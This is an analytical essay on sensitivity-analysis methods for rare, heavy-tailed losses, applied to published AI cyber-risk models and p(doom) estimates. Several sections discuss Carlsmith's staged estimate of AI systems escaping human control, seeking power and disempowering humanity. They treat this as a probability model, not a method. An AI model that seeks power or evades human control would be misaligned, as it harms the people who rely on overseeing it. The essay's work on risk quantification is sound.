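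The third test multiplied 30,000 lognormal inputs, ten of them raised to the 32nd power. Each of those ten accounts for 2.5% of the variance of the log output, which corresponds to a delta of about 0.05, while each of the others accounts for almost none. The middle 95% of outputs span about 340 orders of magnitude, and a few outputs fell outside the range the computer could store. With up to 65,536 runs, only the estimates from cumulative curves were reliable on the original scale. All the methods gave usable results when applied to the logarithm of the output.

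These results strongly support the accuracy of delta, the Kuiper measure and PAWN on sparse outputs, but they do not make the measures more sensitive to the tail, where an accurate delta can still be tiny. An analyst who wants a target or conditional index for a rare loss needs more runs in which that loss occurs.

### Sampling rare losses

Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026) state in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* that plain Monte Carlo simulation needs about 10^(r+2) runs to estimate a probability near 10^(−r) to within 10%. The relative error is about one divided by the square root of the number of times the event occurs, so an error of 10% requires about 100 occurrences. For a one-in-a-million loss, this takes about 100 million runs.

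Importance sampling draws the inputs from a different distribution that produces the loss more often. If f is the original density of the inputs and q the new one, each run gets a weight of f/q, and the estimated probability is the sum of the weights of the runs that produce the loss, divided by the number of all runs. For the sum of X₁ and X₂, the analyst could draw X₂ from a distribution with a tail index of 1 instead of 3. About 1 run in 100 would then exceed 100, and about 19,000 runs would be enough for a 10% error.

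A poor choice of q can make the estimate wrong by many orders of magnitude. Someone who trusted the variance ranking might shift X₁ instead, centring it on 100. More than half of the runs would then exceed 100, but the probability estimated from 10,000 runs would typically be below 10⁻¹⁵, when the true value is about 10⁻⁶. This is because the runs would almost never combine an ordinary X₁ with a huge X₂, which is how such outputs arise.

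Subset simulation reaches rare losses in stages. It keeps the worst runs of an initial sample, such as the worst tenth, and uses the smallest loss among them as the first threshold. It then makes small random changes to the inputs of these runs, rejecting any change that takes the loss back below the threshold, until it has a full sample above the threshold. Each repetition raises the threshold. The probability of exceeding the final threshold is the product of the fractions kept, so six stages that each keep a tenth reach a probability of one in a million.

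Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, warn that such methods can sample mainly one way of failing and miss others. In the sum, only about 1 in 330 outputs above 20 has an X₂ above 20. A stage with 500 independent runs would have a 22% chance of containing none of these, and later stages might then miss the main cause of outputs above 100. Helal and Elvira combine subset simulation with several importance distributions at once to keep more of the ways of failing in the sample.

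Once an analyst has a sample of failures, it can serve several indices without further model runs. Derennes and colleagues estimate three from the same sample:

- The total variation distance between an input's usual distribution and its distribution among failures shows how much the input affects whether failure occurs. It lies between 0 and 1 however rare the failure is.
- The first-order target index equals p/(1 − p) times the variance of the ratio between the input's density among failures and its usual density. This avoids the limit that equally likely bins impose.
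- The delta calculated among the failures alone shows how much the input affects their severity.

The test case was a model of where a spent rocket stage lands. Failure, meaning a landing more than 15 distance units from the predicted point, had a probability of 0.000136. Ordinary delta ranked the error in the stage's compass direction first among six inputs, at 0.18. The first of the three indices ranked that input last, at 0.07, and the error in speed first, at 0.82. The method produced 5,000 failures in about 194,000 runs, whereas plain simulation would have needed about 37 million runs to produce as many.

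The failures in such a sample are not fully independent, because many descend from the same earlier runs. In a two-input test, this dependence raised the estimate of one input's delta among failures to 0.072, when the true value was 0.001. Making ten times as many random changes in the last stage reduced the estimate to 0.021. In a test with a spring-mounted mass, increasing the budget from about 52,000 to 262,500 runs swapped the top two inputs in the ranking by severity. Monteiro and colleagues calculate error bounds for their own indices from the same failures, which takes less computation than repeating the whole simulation.

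### What software computes by default

SALib's delta function returns both delta and the first-order Sobol' index by default. The development version returns three kinds of delta. The "raw" delta uses the runs as they are, the "balanced" delta resamples them so that different ranges of the input appear about equally often, and the "step" delta compares runs in which the input is positive with the rest. Only the raw delta is an estimate under the input distribution the analyst chose. Balancing a heavy-tailed input gives its rare high values far more weight than that distribution does.

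The development version also applies the bootstrap correction incorrectly. It calculates the "original" estimate from a resample instead of the original runs, so both terms of the correction have the same expected bias and the subtraction does not remove it. A dummy input would reveal the remaining bias.

For Julia, SciML's *Delta Moment-Independent Method* documents a similar function with a finer grid. The release notes of the R package *sensitivity* on R-universe list tools for some of the tail measures, including perturbed-law indices for quantiles and superquantiles and a conditional version of HSIC. The main defaults are:

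| Software | Method | Check for noise |
|---|---|---|
| SALib, delta | kernel densities at 100 points, at most 48 bins | 100 bootstrap resamples |
| SALib, PAWN | 10 bins, each compared with the full sample | none |
| SciML, delta | kernel densities at 2,048 points | 500 bootstrap resamples |
| gsaot, transport indices | number of bins set by the user | dummy input and bootstrap, both optional |

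Two analysts can therefore get different scores from the same runs without either making a mistake. Readers can judge a published ranking only if it comes with:

- the number of runs, and how many of them reached the losses of interest
- the number of bins, how the analyst placed them, and the fewest runs in any bin
- any transformation of the output, including what replaced zeros
- the bandwidth rule, if the estimate used kernel densities
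- the score of a dummy input and the bootstrap error ranges
- the sampling distribution used for rare losses, and whether a second one gave the same answer
- the software version, and which of its several scores the ranking uses

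## Delta in published models of AI-enabled cyber risk

Few AI risk models report Borgonovo's delta. An exception is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a December 2025 study led by SaferAI. It estimates how much AI adds to the damage from nine kinds of cyberattack and uses delta to identify the inputs that cause the most uncertainty. The study presents its results as illustrative and advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

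### Nine scenarios and four factors

Each scenario combines a type of attacker, a target and a method. The attackers range from amateurs who send phishing emails to states engaged in espionage. Between these extremes are data theft, the sale of stolen access, denial-of-service attacks, ransomware against small and large firms, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure. In every scenario,

expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

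For example, 200 attackers who each make 10 attempts a year, with a 5% chance of success per attempt and average damage of $300,000 per success, would cause an expected loss of $30 million a year.

The probability of success is itself a product, because an attack must succeed at every step. If an attack has five steps and each works 60% of the time, 8% of attempts succeed. Raising each step's success rate to 70% more than doubles this, to 17%.

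The study calculates the loss at three levels of AI capability. At the baseline level, AI gives attackers negligible help. The "state of the art" level corresponds to the best models of October 2025, and the "saturated" level to a model that can solve the hardest tasks in two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. These labels have become dated as models have improved. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) rejected Cybench as a risk indicator because models already solved about 93% of it, but still counted BountyBench as unsaturated.

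### From experts' guesses to a loss distribution

Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI for one scenario, ransomware against small firms. For the other scenarios, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts with different backgrounds. The human experts gave four numbers for each factor and capability level: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two.

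The study fits a distribution to these numbers. For probabilities it uses the Beta distribution, which lies between 0 and 1. For quantities it uses the PERT distribution, a Beta distribution stretched between a minimum a and a maximum b, with

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6,

where m is the most likely value, which the study equates with the expert's best guess. Since a and m cannot be negative, b is at most six times the mean. The four factors therefore have these upper limits for any one expert:

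| Factor | Distribution | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | PERT | 6 times the mean |
| Attempts per attacker | PERT | 6 times the mean |
| Probability of success | product of Betas | 1 |
| Damage per success | PERT | 6 times the mean |

Each simulation run picks one expert at random, draws every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies the results. This preserves the links between an expert's answers, which mixing answers from different experts would lose. For example, someone who expects AI to attract many more attackers may also expect it to increase the damage.

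### What the deltas show

The study charts delta for each of the four factors in all nine scenarios and at every capability level. It reports that knowing any one factor is not enough to explain the distribution of total risk, and concludes from this that all factors contribute similarly to the uncertainty.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the observation. In the earlier product of three lognormal inputs, no single input explained the output, but one mattered far more than the others, with a delta of 0.40 compared with 0.14 for each of the other two.

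Inputs also differ less in delta than in their shares of variance. If four lognormal factors contributed 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the variance of the logarithm of the loss, their deltas would be about 0.26, 0.21, 0.16 and 0.11.

The delta estimates may also be imprecise because the study uses Gaussian kernels with a Scott's rule bandwidth, which can oversmooth the distributions of skewed outputs. If the three quantities were as skewed as the PERT distribution allows, the bandwidth for 10,000 runs would be about as wide as the median loss. Recalculating the deltas from the logarithm of the loss would be an easy check.

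The study also divides the increase in expected loss, rather than the uncertainty about it, among the factors. It uses Shapley values on the log scale, so each factor's share is proportional to the logarithm of its growth. If AI doubled the number of attackers and the damage, raised the probability of success by half and left attempts unchanged, the shares would be 39%, 39%, 23% and 0%. No factor dominates across the nine scenarios, although attempts per attacker are never the largest contributor. A factor can have a large share of the increase but a small delta if the experts are confident about its growth.

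Some of these shares are negative, partly because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline, which lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same. For example, with a best guess of 1, a PERT range from 0 to 20 has a mean of 4, while a range from 0.5 to 2 has a mean of 1.1. According to the study, this effect probably contributed to an apparent fall in expected loss for espionage and for ransomware against large firms at the state-of-the-art level. The model's rationales also included the claim that current AI tools would hinder the attackers.

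### When disagreement looks like influence

Drawing all factors from one expert at a time can inflate the deltas. The study does not discuss this, but a simple case shows how large the effect could be.

Suppose one expert is sure there are 100 attackers and another is sure there are 110. They agree on attempts and the probability of success, but the first puts the median damage at $1 million and the second at $100 million, each with a lognormal spread of σ = 1. The 10 extra attackers hardly affect the loss. But each simulation run takes all its factors from one expert, so learning that there are 110 attackers reveals that the run came from the second expert and that the damage is probably much larger. The delta for the number of attackers is therefore 0.49. If the simulation drew each factor from an independently chosen expert, it would be 0.02.

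Counting actual attackers would settle a dispute about damage only if beliefs about the two had a common cause. They plausibly do, since both could depend on how capable AI turns out to be. In that case, the deltas correctly describe what an analyst would learn, but they do not show which factor has the most effect within the model.

This mechanism could make the four factors look more alike than they are, because each helps to identify the expert. The size of the effect is unknown. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew with the difficulty of the benchmark task. The simulated experts, who supplied the estimates for at least eight of the nine scenarios, disagreed less, so the effect is probably smaller in those scenarios.

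Computing the deltas within each expert's runs and then averaging them would help to separate disagreement among the experts from the influence of the factors. Treating the choice of expert as a fifth input with its own delta would also help. If that delta were large, more discussion among the experts might reduce the uncertainty more than new data on any one factor.

### Human and simulated tails

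For ransomware against small firms, the study compares the total risk implied by the human experts with that implied by the simulated ones. The simulated experts' probability estimates differed from the human ones by 6% on average and never by more than 15%, but their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these differences, so the increase in total risk implied by the human experts could be more than ten times that implied by the simulated ones.

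The human distribution was also much more skewed. Its mean lay above the interquartile range, so more than three-quarters of the runs fell below the mean. For a lognormal loss, this requires a σ above 1.35, and the worst 1% of outcomes then account for at least 16% of the mean.

To compare tail shapes, the study subtracted the median from each distribution and divided by the interquartile range. On this scale, the human distributions became heavier-tailed as AI capability rose. The simulated distributions had no clear pattern and were least uncertain at the state-of-the-art level. The study suggests that the language model does not reproduce people's growing uncertainty about capabilities nobody has yet observed.

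The study also treats growing variance and flatter densities, which it found in nearly all scenarios, as signs of greater tail risk. But doubling every loss would quadruple the variance and flatten the density without changing the shape of the tail. The rescaled comparison removes this effect of scale, so it is better evidence, though it covers only one scenario.

It is less clear whether the human tail reflects each expert's own uncertainty or disagreement between experts. A single outlier among nine experts could make the tail look heavy. If eight expected a loss of about $1 million and the ninth expected $20 million, the mean would be $3.1 million, but the upper quartile would still be near $1 million. Not all the experts widened their ranges when they disagreed with the group. The correlation between the width of an expert's range and the distance from the group's average varied from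 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38.

### Bounded inputs and fat-tailed damage

None of these distributions has a heavy tail in the strict sense, because a product of bounded factors is bounded. The limit of six times the mean is especially restrictive for damage per attack. Under a power law with a tail index of 1.1, one attack in a thousand would cause more than 48 times the mean damage. PERT distributions describe beliefs about average damage, which should vary less than damage from single attacks. But experts may also be unsure of the average by more than a factor of six.

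Suppose an expert's best guess for average damage is $1 million, with 90% confidence that it lies between $0.5 million and $100 million. A PERT distribution that matches the $100 million figure has a maximum of about $220 million and a mean of about $37 million. A lognormal distribution with the same 90% range has a lower mean, about $26 million, but 30% of that mean comes from values above $220 million. A bounded distribution can therefore give a higher expected loss than an unbounded one, even though it excludes the extreme values that an analyst of catastrophic risk would want to examine.

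The study acknowledges that damage per attack is particularly likely to be fat-tailed and that extreme events are hard to estimate by intuition. Like Murray and colleagues, it recommends modelling such tails separately. It adds that decision makers may prefer to know the probability of exceeding a given loss rather than the expected loss. A target index would be the natural sensitivity measure for that probability.

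Rare outcomes add little to delta, so the published deltas are weak evidence about which factor would drive extreme losses in a model that allowed such losses.

### The average year and the actual year

The nine models follow the method of Murray and colleagues, so their output describes beliefs about the average annual loss, not the loss in a particular year. *Dark Speculation* (2025) describes an alternative in which harmful events arrive at random, each with a loss drawn from a severity distribution. Its simplest version uses an exponential distribution, which is not heavy-tailed.

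Even so, the two approaches can give very different results. Suppose everyone agrees that an attack happens on average once every ten years and causes $10 billion in damage on average. The expected annual loss is $1 billion, with no uncertainty, so there is nothing to rank in a model of beliefs. If severity is exponentially distributed, however, about 90% of years have no loss and 1.4% have losses above $20 billion. A sensitivity analysis of the actual losses would rank the random number of events and their random severity, which the four-factor model leaves out.

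The difference also affects regulation. Anterola and colleagues, who build on the nine scenarios, compare their estimates with the $1 billion of damage that California's SB 53 uses to define a catastrophic risk. They point out that the law's threshold applies to a single incident, while their estimates are expected annual totals. A thousand incidents of $1 million each in a year would total $1 billion, but none would reach the threshold.

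### Sensitivity analysis in later AI risk models

As of early December 2026, no later model of AI losses appears to report delta, PAWN or an estimated tail index. Anterola and colleagues choose the values in their cyber model themselves and test the results by varying the assumed cost of cybercrime without AI. Their central estimate of that cost is $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. At $500 billion, AI companies would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public interface provides to keep the added expected harm below $1 billion. If the added harm is proportional to the cost of cybercrime without AI, the limit would be 7.5% at the low end of the range and 0.75% at the high end. Varying only this cost shows that the limit depends on it, but cannot show how it interacts with the other inputs.

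The measure most similar to those for rare losses comes from a model of AI research progress that doesn't include losses. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether AI research could keep accelerating through better software alone, with no growth in computing power or human staff. This happens in 49% of the simulations. Learning the rate of efficiency progress, meaning how fast the research output from a given amount of computing grows, would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about the answer, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

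Since the outcome is yes or no, the 45% is in effect a first-order target index. If the inputs are independent and the 24% refers to learning all the others jointly, efficiency progress has a total index of 76%, and 31% of the variance comes from its interactions with other inputs. The event's probability is near one half, which also makes it far easier to simulate than a rare catastrophe.

Other recent work discusses extreme outcomes without measuring what drives them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that losses from AI agents could become heavy-tailed, with rare events dominating the expected loss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out a framework for civilisational risk but states that it does not provide calibrated sensitivities or rank the assumptions that dominate the total. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks,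 which represent how the probabilities of variables depend on one another, but leaves building a large one to future research.

### How the field judges its own methods

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts and states that most current models assume independent parameters, usually without justification. Three of its authors also worked on the cyber study. AI capabilities tend to improve together, so a model that helps with one step of an attack will probably help with others. Assuming independence can therefore understate the tail of the risk distribution. If two lognormal factors each have σ = 1, a correlation of 0.5 between their logarithms raises the mean of their product by 65% and its 99.9% quantile by a factor of about 2.7.

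The cyber study avoids part of this problem by fixing the AI's capability level and sampling from one expert's answers at a time. But nothing else appears to link the factors within a single expert's answers.

Validation is harder still, because the catastrophes the models describe have not happened. Workshop participants proposed sensitivity analysis as a partial substitute. Errors in a parameter may matter less if large changes in it barely affect the output. If the ranking of inputs stays the same across different sets of expert estimates, the model is at least internally coherent.

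The results of both tests depend on the sensitivity measure. A parameter that controls the far tail can seem unimportant under delta, and a delta ranking can be stable because rare outcomes hardly affect it. Analysts studying extreme risks should apply the tests to a target index or another measure of the tail.

Participants were also divided on simulated experts. Some saw them as a way around the shortage of people who understand both AI and a particular risk, while others doubted that they had been validated. Jackson and colleagues also worry that using them is circular, because the systems that supply the estimates resemble the ones being assessed. They suggest that many current methods give lower bounds on risk, because the chosen scenarios cover only part of what could go wrong. Ranking the inputs within those scenarios cannot show how important an omitted scenario is.

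## What this means for estimates of AI catastrophe

People often sum up the risk of AI catastrophe in one number, p(doom). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" can mean human extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, and that there is no standard method for calculating the number. Estimates also differ in their output, which may be the probability of a catastrophe, the loss that occurs, or the expected loss given the analyst's assumptions. The same input can be the most influential for one of these outputs and the least influential for another.

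### Three outputs from one model

Suppose an analyst models the deaths that AI might cause over the next decade. With probability q, 8 billion people die. Otherwise, there is a 50% chance of an accident that kills 100,000. The analyst thinks q is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1.99%, for an average of 1%.

The probability of extinction-level harm is q. Expected deaths are 0.85 million if q is low and 159 million if it is high. Since q is the only uncertain input to these two outputs, it accounts for all their variation.

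Realised deaths are 0, 100,000 or 8 billion, and q explains very little of their variation. Learning q raises or lowers the probability of extinction by 0.99 percentage points, so its delta is 0.0099. Its first-order Sobol' index is also 0.0099, because the rest of the variation depends on chance. The total index of q is about 0.50, but this is the share of variance that would remain, on average, for someone who knew how chance would turn out but not q. Nobody can know that, so the total index is a poor guide to research here.

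Now suppose the analyst is also unsure about the accident, and thinks its probability, r, is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The scores become:

| Output | Delta, q | Delta, r | First-order index, q | First-order index, r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of extinction-level harm | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability of at least 100,000 deaths | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0002 | nearly 1 |
| Expected deaths | 0.50 | 0.50 | nearly 1 | 0.0000002 |
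| Realised deaths | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.000000002 |

Delta cannot exceed 0.50 for an input with two equally likely values. When the output is expected deaths, delta gives q and r the same score because it ignores the size of losses, as in the earlier two-factor model. When the output is realised deaths, delta ranks r far above q, even though extinction accounts for 99.9% of expected deaths.

The first two rows differ only in what counts as a catastrophe, yet the first-order ranking reverses. Real definitions vary this much. California's SB 53 sets one threshold at 50 deaths and another at $1 billion in damage, as Jackson and colleagues note. In the example, the average probability of catastrophe is 50.5% under the 50-death threshold, compared with 1% for extinction.

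The right output to analyse depends on the decision. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate how much extinction risk a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. In their baseline scenario, transformative AI raises growth to 30% a year but brings a one-off risk of extinction when it takes over. They find that society should develop it only if p(doom) is below 0.28%. An analyst who accepted this limit would oppose development at the average q of 1%, but support it if q turned out to be 0.01%. Learning q is therefore valuable for this decision, even though q explains only 1% of the variance in realised deaths.

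As examples of claims their method could support, Murray and colleagues give a probability that annual cyber damage exceeds some amount and 90% confidence that the *expected* annual damage exceeds $1 billion. Only the second claim matches their output, which leaves out chance. They mention a two-level simulation as a possible extension. Its outer loop would draw values for uncertain quantities such as q and r, and its inner loop would draw outcomes given those values. This would produce all three outputs, but rare events would still be a problem. At q = 0.0001, an inner loop of 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of containing no extinctions, so it is better to calculate the extinction probability directly.

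### Why the mean can lie far above the median

Some estimates multiply the probabilities of successive stages. The best known comes from Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which considers AI systems that escape human control and seek power before 2070. Each stage is conditional on the ones before it:

| Stage | Probability | Overall probability if this stage were certain |
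|---|---|---|
| Capable systems that plan and understand power become feasible | 65% | 7.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 6.4% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 12.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 12.8% |
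| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

The product is 5.1%. The last column shows that increasing either of the two 40% stages could raise it the most. AI agents have advanced so much since the estimate was made that 65% looks low for the first stage, but even raising it to 100% would bring the total only to 7.9%. In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note putting the overall probability above 10%.

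Carlsmith also tried low and high values for the stages, which gave totals of about 1% and 40%. Moderate changes to the stages produce this wide range because they compound. The geometric average of the six stages is 61% in the central estimate, 46% in the low one and 86% in the high one. A reader who gave the three totals equal weight would have a median of 5% but a mean of 15%, with 87% of that mean coming from the high total.

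If the stages are independent, the mean of their product equals the product of their means, so uncertainty about the stages leaves the mean unchanged. It can, however, push the median far below the mean. Suppose each of six stages is equally likely to have a probability of 0.1 or 0.9. The mean of the product is 1.6%, while the median is 0.07%. All six probabilities are 0.9 in one case out of 64. The product is then 53%, and this case accounts for more than half of the mean.

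The mean also depends on whether the stage probabilities rise and fall together. If all six are 0.1 or all six are 0.9, the mean rises from 1.6% to 27%, although each stage still averages 0.5. Carlsmith warns that people who estimate stages one by one may treat them as less correlated than they are.

A model with two independent stages can illustrate which inputs determine the mean. Stage A has a 90% chance of having a probability of 0.5 and a 10% chance of being nearly impossible. Stage B's probability has a 90% chance of being 0.05 and a 10% chance of being 0.5. The probability that both stages occur has a mean of 0.043 and a median of 0.025.

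| | Stage A | Stage B |
|---|---|---|
| Likely value (90%) | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Unlikely value (10%) | 0.0005 | 0.5 |
| Mean overall probability if the stage has its likely value | 4.8% | 2.3% |
| Mean overall probability if the stage has its unlikely value | 0.005% | 22.5% |
| Share of variance on a log scale | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Delta | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| First-order index | 0.05 | 0.86 |

Learning more about stage A could greatly lower the risk estimate, while learning more about stage B could greatly raise it. On a log scale, A matters more because its unlikely value is a thousand times lower than its likely one. B matters more for the mean, because good news can lower a 4.3% risk by at most 4.3 percentage points, whereas bad news about B raises it by 18. Delta does not distinguish between the two stages. Someone who wants to reduce expected deaths should study B first.

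### Did uncertainty "dissolve" the risk?

In the 2022 contest essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates argued that forecasters had overlooked how skewed such products are. Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk to estimate probabilities for stages similar to Carlsmith's, assuming that advanced AI is invented. Bates then simulated 5,000 estimates, taking the answer for each stage from a randomly chosen respondent. More than half of the simulated risks were below 3%, while about 5% of them were 50% or higher. The mean was 9.65%, but Bates's headline figure was 1.6%.

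The headline figure is a geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, one converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the n odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back to a probability. This method gives the wrong answer for expected loss, although there are arguments for using it to combine several people's estimates of the same quantity. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%, the probability of a catastrophe is 10%, but the geometric mean of odds gives 1.6%. For an event that would kill 8 billion people, the expected deaths are 804 million, whereas the lower figure gives 125 million.

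Drawing each stage from a different respondent also loses the links between a person's answers, which the cyber study preserved. When Bates multiplied each respondent's own answers instead, the mean rose to about 17% and the geometric mean of odds rose to 2.3%. The headline figure was also sensitive to extreme answers, rising to about 7% when Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of answers for each stage.

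Bates was right that the typical simulated risk is far below the mean, and that it would be valuable to find out whether the real risk is high or low. To see which stages could reveal this, the essay compared the answers behind simulated risks below 3% with those behind risks above 35%. This is a form of Monte Carlo filtering, which suits the question better than delta would. One of the two most informative stages was whether power-seeking AI could grow strong enough to disempower humanity. However, the typical risk of 1.6% should not replace the mean when calculating expected harm.

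### When the tail is a guess

The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* accepts forecasting as an academic activity and as something companies may find useful, but objects to governments basing costly restrictions on speculative estimates that reasonable people can reject. The problem for sensitivity analysis is that nobody has observed the tail of an input such as q. An analyst has to choose a distribution for it, and that choice may determine the ranking of the inputs.

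Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assigns a distribution to each main input of an economic model and runs 10 million simulations. Extinction risk is uniform between 0 and 2%, with a mean of 1%. The share of this risk that spending could eliminate is uniform between 0 and 1. The effectiveness of spending, meaning the fraction of the removable risk that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate, is uniform between 0 and 0.99. The value of a life ranges from $5 million to $15 million, and the period of danger from 5 to 20 years.

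The best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year when every input is at its central value. The average over the simulations is 8.1%, and the best level is zero in 33.1% of them. The mean is below the central estimate because the best level rises less than proportionally with the risk. For example, doubling the extinction risk from 1% to 2% raises it only from 15.8% to 23.2%.

In Jones's approximate formula, spending is worthwhile if this product is above 1:

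effectiveness × years × removable share × extinction risk × value of life.

The value of life is discounted and measured in years of consumption. The three inputs whose ranges start at 0 account for more than 90% of the variance of the product's logarithm, because a uniform distribution that starts at 0 includes values many times smaller than its mean. If extinction risk, one of the three, ranged from 0.5% to 1.5% instead, its mean would still be 1%, but its share of the log variance would fall from about 30% to about 4%, making it one of the least important inputs without any new evidence about AI.

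The usual reply is to rerun the model with other distributions. Jones does this with an extinction risk between 0 and 10%, which raises average spending to 20.7% of GDP and lowers the share of simulations with no spending to 12.8%. This check is sensible because Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. But it changes only the scale of the input. Multiplying every value of the extinction risk by five leaves its share of the log variance unchanged, so the check could not have shown how much that share depends on the lower limit. Useful reruns also change the shape of the distribution, especially in the tail.

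Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty*, offer a test that needs no new model runs. They divide the input space into boxes and work out whether giving each box more probability would raise or lower an input's total index. They then shift the probabilities of all the boxes in the directions that change the index most, and recalculate the index by reweighting the existing runs. The analyst chooses how large the shifts may be, and can look for a damaging change in the distribution without guessing its form.

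The method works less well for catastrophic tails. Its theory assumes bounded inputs and outputs, and, as with perturbed-law indices, the existing runs may contain few extreme outcomes. The shifts are also too small. If the density may change by up to 50% before rescaling, no region can become more than three times as likely, but a guess about the probability of extinction could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. The analyst therefore needs new runs with different tails.

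Rerunning the analysis with different distributions can show whether a conclusion depends on the choice of distribution, though not which distribution is right. Growiec and Prettner find that, if AI development cannot be stopped, society should be willing to pay at least 10% of its consumption each year to avoid the risk. This holds even for the low probabilities they associate with the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing several models and checking whether they rank the options the same way, even if their estimates of the damage differ.

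The objection is strong when a single ranking is used to justify an expensive rule, but weaker when the ranking only guides research, because studying the wrong input first is a much smaller mistake than adopting the wrong policy. Anyone who decides how much to spend on prevention relies on some view of the tail, so refusing to state a distribution does not avoid the problem.

### Scenarios the model leaves out

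Scenarios that a model omits, already a problem for the cyber models, may matter more than any listed input. Carlsmith says the six-stage estimate is a lower bound for catastrophes from power-seeking AI, because such catastrophes could happen without all six stages. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for these cases. The estimate also excludes catastrophes in which people use AI to seize power.

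Carlsmith's estimate of about 5% is a lower bound only if the stage probabilities are accurate. Carlsmith gives reasons why they could be too low, such as people's reluctance to give any stage a very high probability, which lowers the total as stages are added. Carlsmith also notes that they could be too high, because detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong and the people who discuss this risk most are those already worried about it. As a partial check, Carlsmith condensed the argument into three stages with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. This agreement is weak evidence because Carlsmith chose both sets of numbers.

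One way to deal with missing scenarios is to give them an input of their own. Engineers call this a leak term, meaning the probability that the event happens by a route outside the model. Murray and colleagues acknowledge its importance but set it to zero for simplicity. If P is the probability from the modelled routes and ℓ is the leak, and the two are independent, the total probability is

1 − (1 − P)(1 − ℓ).

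In the model with stages A and B, suppose there is a 10% chance that other routes carry a 20% risk and a 90% chance that they carry none. This leak averages 2% and raises the mean total probability from 4.3% to 6.2%. The first-order indices are now 0.48 for B, 0.44 for the leak and 0.03 for A. The leak adds less than a third of the mean total risk but explains almost as much of the variance as B, the most important stage.

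The distribution of the leak is also a guess, perhaps the least reliable one in the model. Including it still lets readers see how much of the result comes from risks nobody has modelled, and replace the guess with their own. A large index for the leak would suggest looking for new scenarios before refining the estimates for known ones.

Despite the omission, a ranking of the listed inputs can still help someone choose between studies of those inputs. A lower bound can also be enough to show that a risk is too high. If the known routes alone carry a 5% risk of extinction, the total exceeds Growiec and Prettner's limit of 0.28%. But if the known routes carry a 0.1% risk, the total could be above or below the limit. Jackson and colleagues suggest that enforcing risk thresholds may require conservative assumptions and upper bounds, while lower bounds may be enough for setting priorities.

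### What an assessor should report

An assessor should state the output, at least one measure of the whole distribution, at least one measure of the tail or expected loss, and the threshold that defines a catastrophe. For the model with uncertain q and r, the report could contain:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output | expected deaths over the next decade, given the analyst's assumptions |
| Whole-distribution measure | delta: 0.50 for both q and r |
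| Expected-loss measure | optimal-transport index with distance as the cost: nearly 1 for q, 0.0005 for r |
| Threshold | 1 billion deaths; the probability of exceeding it is 0.01% or 1.99%, depending only on q |

The two measures give different results because r changes expected deaths by about 80,000, while q changes them by 158 million. A reader who saw only the deltas would think the two inputs are equally worth studying.

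The assessor should also give the mean and the median, since they can differ by a factor of 20 in a model with six stages. The estimate should come with the distribution of each input, the assumed correlations, and the size of the leak term, even if it is zero. If a rerun with a different tail changes which input ranks first, the assessor should publish both rankings and explain which assumption causes the difference.
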